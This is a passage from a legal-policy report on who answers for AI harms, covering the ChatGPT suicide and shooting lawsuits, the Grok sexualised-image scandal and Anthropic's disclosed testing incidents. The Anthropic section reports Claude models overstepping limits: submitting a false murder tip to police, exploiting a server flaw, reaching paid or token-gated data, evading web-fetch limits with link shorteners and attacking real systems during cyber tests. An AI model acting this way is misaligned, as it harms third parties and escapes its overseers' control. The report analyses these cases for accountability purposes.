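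A related problem for the Raines is that American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had a special responsibility to prevent it. OpenAI's safeguards for suicidal users are some evidence that it foresaw the risk, but not that it took on the kind of responsibility for each user that a hospital has for its patients.

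### The user as a deployer

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487* (2026) names OpenAI as the developer of ChatGPT, and both OpenAI and the accused student as its deployers. This fits the current guide, under which anyone who intentionally uses a system can be a deployer. But the editors created the record in May 2026, before that wording took effect in October, so they may have been following their older habit of listing attackers.

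The AI Incident Database's page *OpenAI* lists the case among those in which OpenAI was both developer and deployer. The page does not show that the case's record includes a second deployer.

The database treats similar users differently from one case to the next.

| Case | Alleged developer | Alleged deployer | Where the user appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | OpenAI, GPT-4o and ChatGPT | The same three | Among those harmed |
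| Florida State University | OpenAI | OpenAI and the accused | As a deployer |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI, and two general classes of developer | OpenAI | Only in the description |

Adam Raine also used ChatGPT intentionally, but the AI Incident Database's editors sensibly did not list him as a deployer. However, *Incident 1192* (2025) lists two products, GPT-4o and ChatGPT, as developers and deployers, which gives readers no information about who was responsible.

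The Tumbler Ridge record covers a shooting in Canada. OpenAI disclosed afterward that it had banned the shooter's account months before the attack. The editors included the case because of how OpenAI flagged the account and decided what to do next. OpenAI alone operated that process, so it makes sense to leave the user out of the deployer field. The records of the two shootings therefore differ because of which event the editors chose to record, not because of what the users did.

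In the Florida case, separate fields for the operator and the user would distinguish the company that ran the service from the person who allegedly used it for a violent purpose. They would also make readers less likely to assume that this man, who has pleaded not guilty, has been proven to have caused the incident. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter*, an AI-generated summary from the organisation's monitor, simply calls him "the attacker".

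### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then died. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for conversations describing gun violence. Staff reviewed the conversations and discussed whether to alert the police. They banned the account but decided not to alert the police because they saw no credible and imminent threat, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*.

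The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the shooter got around the ChatGPT ban with a second account. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police before the attack.

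Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California that month, and British Columbia sued there in September. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

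These plaintiffs have a much easier argument about knowledge than Joshi does. OpenAI cannot say it had no idea this user might be dangerous, because its staff had read her conversations and considered calling the police over them. That is still less than knowing she would attack a school eight months later. The families allege that OpenAI did know she was planning an attack, and the transcripts should help settle whether it did.

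The claim that one call would have prevented the shooting is harder to prove. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, local police already knew that the shooter was unstable and had been called to her home after she started a fire. A call from OpenAI might have led them to search for weapons or arrange treatment, or they might have visited again without taking further action.

California has imposed a comparable duty on psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. OpenAI is not a therapist, and a person who plans to attack a school may not name a victim. But the reason for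 the duty also applies to OpenAI's reviewers, who may be the only people outside the conversation who know about the threat.

The privacy objection begins with the number of innocent people who would have to come under suspicion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of an assistant's 100 million users are planning an attack. An automated filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. If the company reported every flag, the police would hear about roughly 1,100 innocent people for each real attacker. If staff first read the flagged conversations, dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 72 of the 90 real cases, the police would receive 1,072 reports, and one in 15 would be right.

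That is a far better list, but to produce it the company has read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people, and it still reported 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 might include novelists, frightened teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts they would never act on. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If people expect one, those who most need to talk may not confide in the assistant or anyone else.

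The objection has less force in the Tumbler Ridge case than against monitoring in general, because OpenAI had already read the conversations and acted on them. It still had to weigh the harm of telling the police against the danger of telling nobody. Banning the account did more to protect OpenAI's service than to protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge, and it could have prevented the company from seeing what the user wrote next.

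The weakest part of OpenAI's threshold was the requirement that a threat be imminent. Someone can plan a serious attack without setting a date, and the police or a doctor have more time to help if they hear about it early. A better rule would require a report when trained reviewers find a credible plan to kill or seriously injure people, even if it is not imminent, and would limit the report to what the police need. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. It is unsettled whether a chat assistant counts as a hosting service.

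The Gentle Light noted that Canadian privacy law allows companies to give personal information to the authorities but does not require it. The decision to disclose therefore depended on OpenAI's own threshold. According to Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*, Canadian ministers summoned the company to Ottawa and warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not.

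If a company had to report a danger only when its staff knew about it, it could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers. The company would also have to be required to review at least the conversations that its own filters mark as most serious. If it has no process for acting on what its filters detect, it should not be able to plead ignorance of it. The same applies to the Raines' case, in which the filters allegedly flagged hundreds of messages.

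In April 2026, a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. Once a person in danger has complained about a named user, the company no longer has to search millions of conversations to find the danger.

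### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that each filed in their own state's court, but that they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. With Florida's suit, nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims.

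The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate human emotion so that people would trust it and keep using it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

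Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's offer to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

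As in Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, a claim about misleading statements does not require proof of what caused a particular death. A user's breach of OpenAI's terms would also be mostly irrelevant, because the claim concerns what OpenAI told the public. The terms could even count against OpenAI if the risks listed there contradicted what the company told parents.

The suits are less useful to the families because civil penalties normally go to the state, and a finding that OpenAI exaggerated its product's safety would not establish that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death or Tiru Chabba's. Still, an order to change the product could do more to prevent future deaths than damages paid years later.

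### Four questions, three cases

| Question | Raine | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm? | OpenAI, by answering differently or alerting his parents | The gunman; perhaps whoever kept the weapon; OpenAI, if it could have recognised a plan | The shooter; perhaps OpenAI and the police together |
| Who knew or could have known? | OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 messages | OpenAI says it could not have known | OpenAI's staff had read the conversations |
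| Whom can the harmed people reach? | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI, and possibly the university and sheriff's office | OpenAI and Altman, but not the shooter, who died |
| Is a necessary duty left with nobody? | Telling a parent about a child in danger | Looking for signs of a planned attack | Telling the police about a user it has banned |

In all three cases, OpenAI was the developer and, in the database's terms, also a deployer, so those labels cannot explain why the answers differ.

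How much OpenAI could have done to prevent the deaths depends on how large a part ChatGPT played in them. Adam Raine's parents blame ChatGPT's replies to their son, which OpenAI controlled. In the two shootings, someone also had to obtain a weapon and decide to use it. Other people therefore had opportunities to intervene, and it is less certain that OpenAI alone could have prevented the deaths.

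The cases rank differently on what OpenAI knew. The argument that OpenAI should have warned someone is strongest in Tumbler Ridge, where employees read the conversations, although the company's influence over the crime may have been small. In Florida, the plaintiffs first have to show that the company should have noticed anything. The Raines' case falls between the two, because a court may have to decide whether a company knows what only its software has detected.

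The harmed people can all find OpenAI, which is a large advantage over the victims of an anonymous hobbyist. Unlike Adam, the bystanders can't be accused of breaking the terms of use, but they face the added difficulty of first persuading a court that OpenAI owed them a duty of care.

The missing duties also apply at different stages. A company has to monitor conversations to detect a danger, and it has to detect the danger before it can warn a parent or the police. OpenAI set its own rules for each stage and followed them in the Tumbler Ridge case.

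## Users, developer and platform in the Grok image scandal

Grok, a chat assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered users both in private and in public on the social network X, whereas the people in the ChatGPT cases wrote to the assistant in private. Around New Year 2026, users asked Grok for sexualised pictures of real people, and it posted huge numbers of these pictures. The case therefore involves a developer, users and a platform, which is a service on which people publish material for others to see.

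xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026. Separate legal entities still run Grok and X, so regulators have had to decide which of them to investigate.

### From launch to restriction

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, xAI had developed the feature and integrated it into X, and users could invoke it with a request as simple as "put her in a bikini". Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children or put them in sexual positions. Musk joined in early on by reposting bikini pictures of himself and others, including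 Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and, on 14 January, added technical restrictions on using it to undress people. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the companies also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. Several countries banned Grok altogether.

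These measures did not end the problem. Later in January, the standalone Grok app was reportedly still undressing people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok.

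### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made on X in the 11 days from 29 December and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million.

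The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. This is roughly consistent with CCDH's estimate of almost two million in 11 days.

CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children is less precise. It is based on about 100 images, or 0.5% of the sample, and chance alone could easily make a count that small a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a firmer claim than the method supports.

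CCDH did not check whether the people shown had consented, so its 3 million images must include some lawful ones. The estimates also leave out anything people made in the standalone app.

### Requesting, building, permitting and publishing

Four separate acts led to each picture, and the last of them worked differently on X than in the standalone app.

| Act | On X | In the standalone app |
|---|---|---|
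| Requesting the image | User | User |
| Building a model that can make it | xAI | xAI |
| Choosing settings that allow it | xAI, and X for its own service | xAI |
| Publishing it | Grok's account, on X, at the user's request | User, if anyone |

The public doesn't know how xAI and X divided the decisions about settings. xAI controlled what the model refused to do, but X decided to offer the feature. Someone at one of the companies also decided to let Grok's account post the resulting images without a check that would have blocked them.

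Someone who makes a fake nude with one tool must then upload it to a social network, which can catch the picture at that step. On X, a user could generate and post the image with a single sentence to Grok. Grok's reply could also appear directly beneath the victim's own photograph, where her friends and colleagues would see it. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* makes the related point that embedding Grok in X gave its deepfakes a much wider audience.

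Whoever made an image, a platform can do things that a developer cannot. It can slow the image's spread, remove it, suspend the account of the user who requested it and give the victim a way to complain. But it normally cannot stop people from making images elsewhere. In the Grok case, companies under common ownership held both the platform's powers and the developer's.

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the EU AI Act has a separate role for platforms. The database would probably list both X and the users as deployers. Under the Act, xAI is clearly Grok's provider.

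### Whether the users alone should answer

At the start of January, X's Safety account said that anyone who used or prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). This position resembles OpenAI's misuse defence, which is weak against victims who never agreed to any terms.

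The statement is right about the users. Someone who asks for a picture of a classmate without her clothes knows what he is doing, and a permissive tool doesn't excuse him. But the comparison with uploading leaves out xAI's role. A person who uploads an illegal picture already has the picture, whereas Grok made the picture and its account posted it.

Punishing users afterwards was also impractical at this scale. CCDH's estimate works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. If each image took 30 seconds to review, X would have needed 95 reviewers on duty at all times. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

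She argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She relies partly on unproven accusations, including a complaint that xAI failed to use standard industry safeguards and a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. The companies' own conduct in January is better evidence, because they restricted the feature within 16 days of launching it and so could probably have launched it with restrictions.

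However, the first restriction was a poor one, because charging for the feature reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify but does not stop a paying customer. Reports about the standalone app suggest that the later filters did not cover every way of accessing the same model.

Filters can also block lawful edits, such as a swimwear shop's changes to its own advertisements, and xAI can fairly ask lawmakers to take that into account. This drawback is still small compared with those of expecting millions of users to restrain themselves. Under Calabresi's reasoning, most of the burden of prevention therefore falls on xAI and X, though users remain to blame for what they requested.

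### The British investigation of X but not xAI

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X did enough to assess the risk of such images, limit their spread and remove them, as the Online Safety Act requires of platforms.

On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was not investigating xAI. The Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but it was considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate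 a fake nude if Grok posted it on X, but not if a user made the same image in the app and kept it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating both companies. Its inquiry covers Grok's development and deployment, because either can involve unlawful use of personal data.

British criminal law also changed during the scandal. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including one made by AI, was already illegal, but creating or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February. In early January, a user who asked for a fake nude of an adult could therefore argue that he had shared nothing, since Grok's account had posted the picture. A prosecutor could reply that the user had caused Grok to post it. If the picture showed a child, possessing it was already a crime.

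Ofcom spent part of February and March testing X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 14 October, it had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional decision. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

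### X's risk reports and the Digital Services Act

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. That law requires the largest online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, and to report each year on how they do so. X's three reports never mentioned Grok. Vergnolle, who studied them, found that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and had concentrated on age checks and children's access to the platform.

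Vergnolle finds that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. She therefore rejects the defence, which X could raise, that Grok is another company's product. Her argument is strongest for the version that replied to posts on X, because the platform's users could hardly avoid its output. She wants the Commission to stop platforms from choosing which integrated services to report on.

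The omission also weakens enforcement of the AI Act. Under the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, a very large platform's own risk assessment is the "first point of entry" when the Commission examines an AI system embedded in that platform. If X leaves Grok out of its assessment, the Commission learns nothing about Grok from that first step, although it can still investigate directly.

The case was unresolved on 3 December. The Commission has fined X 120 million euros under the same law, but for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to have that fine annulled. A fine over Grok would probably meet similar opposition.

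### The EU ban and whom it binds

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

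| Party | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a system intended to make such material | Always for child sexual abuse material; for other intimate images, if the person has not consented |
| Provider of any other system | If such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the safeguards are inadequate |
| Deployer | Only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material |
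| Private user | Not at all, because the Act does not count him as a deployer |
| Platform or app store | Only if it is also a provider or deployer |

The ban therefore applies to the developer of a general assistant, regardless of its terms of use. After January, xAI could not plausibly call this kind of misuse unforeseeable. The dispute would be about its safeguards, which must match the state of the art and either prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. A provider that still controls its system, for instance through a website, could also be expected to follow up on cases of misuse.

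The ban cannot apply to the images of January 2026, and it would not have covered all of them. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. A user who writes "remove her clothes" is requesting a prohibited image, but one who writes "put her in a bikini" usually is not. CCDH's figure of 3 million is therefore not an estimate of how many images would violate the ban.

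A private user who uses AI to undress a neighbour in an image may still breach national criminal law. An advertising agency that made such an image for a campaign would be a deployer, and would breach both prohibitions if the neighbour were a child. A hobbyist who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model is harder to classify. If removing them takes significant technical work, the ban may not apply to the model's original maker, and the hobbyist may not count as a provider.

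Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

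Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. Her point is fair about X, which already had a duty to assess risks before the scandal. But the Digital Services Act covers platforms, while the ban also applies to developers whose apps are not part of one.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota was the first US state to ban nudification technology outright. Its law bars any website or app from letting users generate realistic fake nudes of an identifiable person, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps*. Like the EU ban, it targets whoever offers the tool. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 instead makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

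Minnesota's legislators passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The court refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July, and Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Frank reasoned that xAI would have acted sooner if it had feared irreparable harm.

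Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. xAI could evidently restrict its product for one state, though it objected to being required to. A federal appeals court has since sided with xAI and put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The courts have not yet decided whether the ban is constitutional.

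### Section 230 and images from a company's own model

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". A provider of content is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. If a user uploads a fake nude to X, the user provided it, and Section 230 generally protects X from being sued as its publisher.

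Section 230's protection fits Grok's images poorly. The user supplies a photograph and a short instruction, but the model generates the naked body, which is the part that makes the picture unlawful. In a 2008 case involving the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a site loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal. Under that test, xAI looks like at least a co-creator.

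xAI could answer that Grok is a neutral tool that does what users tell it, like photo-editing software. But someone using ordinary software has to create the false body himself, and that is exactly the work Grok takes over.

X's position is less clear. If xAI provided the images, X could say they came from "another" provider, since the two are separate legal entities. A victim would reply that X helped create the images by building Grok into its service and letting it post. Whether X is protected could then depend on the legal separation between two companies in the same group, which few users would notice.

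There is little case law to settle this. In a case over a different Minnesota law, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides the state's ban on certain election deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. That law punishes people who share deepfakes, so her ruling does not decide who counts as the creator when a company's own model makes the image. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, including those over child sexual abuse material.

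### What the people in the pictures can expect

Each user could have prevented a few images by not asking for them. xAI could have prevented most of the images by testing the feature and filtering its output before launch, and X could have kept Grok from posting edited photographs of people. Each company could have done its part without the other's permission.

Both companies could have known early on, because the images were public, Musk had reposted some of the milder ones, and Ofcom contacted X on 5 January. The first restriction came four days later. At CCDH's average rate, Grok would have made about 1.1 million more sexualised images in those four days.

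The victims can identify xAI and X, unlike victims of many deepfakes whose developer is unknown, but getting compensation is harder. Fines do not go to the victims, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover harm to reputation or privacy alone. The EU ban does not affect victims' claims under national law over their image, privacy and dignity. In the United States, their claims against the companies may depend on Section 230.

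Some necessary duties are still missing. In Britain, Ofcom cannot act against the creation of illegal images in the standalone app, and the EU ban does not cover most of the bikini pictures. Neither company has a clear duty to tell a woman that Grok has made a sexualised picture of her, so she cannot ask X to remove it unless she or someone she knows comes across it.

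## Who is responsible when a model does harm during testing

In the Grok case, xAI and X could at least point to the users who had asked for the pictures. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved no ordinary users. Its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on other organisations' websites while Anthropic was testing the models or using them for its own work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents it reports into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*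 (Aydogan, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

Evaluators can be responsible for harm they cause during a test, as in these incidents, or for harm a system does after they pass it.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page described an unsolved homicide and included a Philadelphia Police Department tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the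 killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the company acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the model had to judge that for itself. Anthropic could have banned all form submissions or run the test on saved copies of the pages.

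Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review, but it could have warned them before then that one of their tips might be false.

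The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached homicide investigators, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to ABC News, officials did not explain why the tip had gone to spam, so luck may have played a part.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them, and it is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. Anthropic acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough, which makes its controls on the test environment more important.

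Under Pennsylvania law, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime while knowing they have none. A person who typed the same tip could have been charged. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so the offence does not fit the company well.

### Anthropic's roles in the test

Anthropic made, ran and tested the model. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, it would be the model's provider. It would also be a deployer because it was using the system for its own purposes, which makes it a clearer case than the maker of a chat app. Outside high-risk uses, neither role would have required Anthropic to keep the model away from the police form.

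The AI Incident Database normally excludes errors that stay inside testing. This error left the test when the model submitted the form, but a spam filter outside Anthropic's system stopped the tip from reaching investigators. The case therefore looks like a near harm under the database's rules. Anthropic would appear as both developer and deployer, and the police department as a nearly harmed party. The database has no field for evaluators, so readers would learn only from the written description that the deployment was a test.

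### Tests that outside organisations run

Anthropic also disclosed more serious incidents in 2026 from cybersecurity tests built by others. In these tests, evaluators ask a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They switch off the safeguards that normally block such activity so they can measure what the model can do.

| | Police tip | Outside partner's tests | UK AI Security Institute's test |
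|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the test | Anthropic | A company working with Anthropic | A government body |
| Internet access | Intended | Left on by mistake | Intended |
| Result | One false tip, marked as spam | Unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents | Effects on real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs |

In the partner's tests, the instructions incorrectly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the test environment online. One of the fictional targets also shared its name with a real website.

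The partner could have prevented these incidents by checking the connection before the tests began. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests had ended. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which was discovered only in August.

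The faulty set-up does not fully explain the model's behaviour. When researchers altered one of the records to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The partner is responsible for the open connection, but Anthropic shares responsibility for the harm because it trained the model that used the connection.

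The OECD's automated monitor gives less detail about this division. The summary in its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) names Anthropic and mentions misconfigured test environments, but does not mention the partner.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK institute deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its normal practice for such tests but no longer is. It therefore cannot blame a misconfiguration. Live access can make a test more realistic, but the strangers whose computers the model might reach have not agreed to take part.

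Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of precautions. Testers should cut off the internet by default, check that the test environment is sealed, make sure the task is solvable and monitor every run as it happens. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if someone has left the connection on. Calabresi's reasoning supports this arrangement because each tester can easily check its own environment, and Anthropic can make them all do so by withholding the model from those that don't.

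### The AI Act's exemption for testing

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Companies can therefore look for faults in an unfinished product without first meeting the Act's requirements. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

If the police tip had happened in the EU, Anthropic could not easily have relied on this exclusion, because it had released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. It could have argued, however, that it was testing a new, unreleased agent that ran on Haiku.

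It is harder to decide whether the partner's tests of unreleased models count as real-world testing. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The partner meant to run a simulation. If that intention is decisive, the accident stays within the exemption, and a careless tester has fewer duties than one who openly tests a product among the public. It would make more sense to treat the test as leaving the laboratory when the model reached a stranger's server, but the words "intended purpose" make that reading difficult.

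Responsibility for harm during testing would change little for a general-purpose model, because the EU AI Act's detailed rules on real-world testing concern high-risk systems. Under those rules, a company needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of participants. It also remains liable under other laws for any damage.

Even when the exemption applies, it removes only duties under the AI Act. Negligence, data protection and computer crime laws still cover the test. The Product Liability Directive is less helpful to injured people, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market. Someone injured by an unreleased model would therefore usually have to prove that the tester or the developer was careless.

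### The breast implant case

The best European precedent on approving a dangerous product concerns breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received a pair in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, after the French authorities exposed the fraud. The manufacturer was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. TÜV was the manufacturer's "notified body", an organisation that EU law authorises to assess products before they go on sale.

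*Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017) concerned implants made with the wrong silicone. TÜV had visited the manufacturer eight times and announced each visit in advance. Schmitt argued that checking the invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test the implants or read business records. But if it had evidence that a product might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job.

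The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left national law to decide when patients can claim compensation from those bodies. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because there was no evidence that TÜV had received such a warning. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other patients. EU law has since required surprise inspections of medical device manufacturers.

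The ruling carries over most directly to the notified bodies that assess some high-risk systems under the AI Act, such as AI in medical devices. These bodies must also carry liability insurance, unless a member state assumes the liability.

The ruling fits the evaluator in Ines's case less well. The manufacturer could not legally sell its implants without TÜV's approval, but the maker of a chat assistant can ignore the evaluator's report and release the model. If the evaluator had missed the invented refund rules, Ines would have to show that the maker would have fixed them had it known. The ruling's duty to act on warning signs does suit her case. It would be unfair to blame the evaluator for every fault in a model that can discuss anything, but once she had seen it invent one refund rule, she had good reason to test for others.

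A public endorsement makes the evaluator's position more like TÜV's. In *Hanberg v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. If an evaluator lets a company advertise a companion chatbot as "independently tested and safe for children", parents may rely on that claim in the same way, whereas they would not see a confidential report to the developer.

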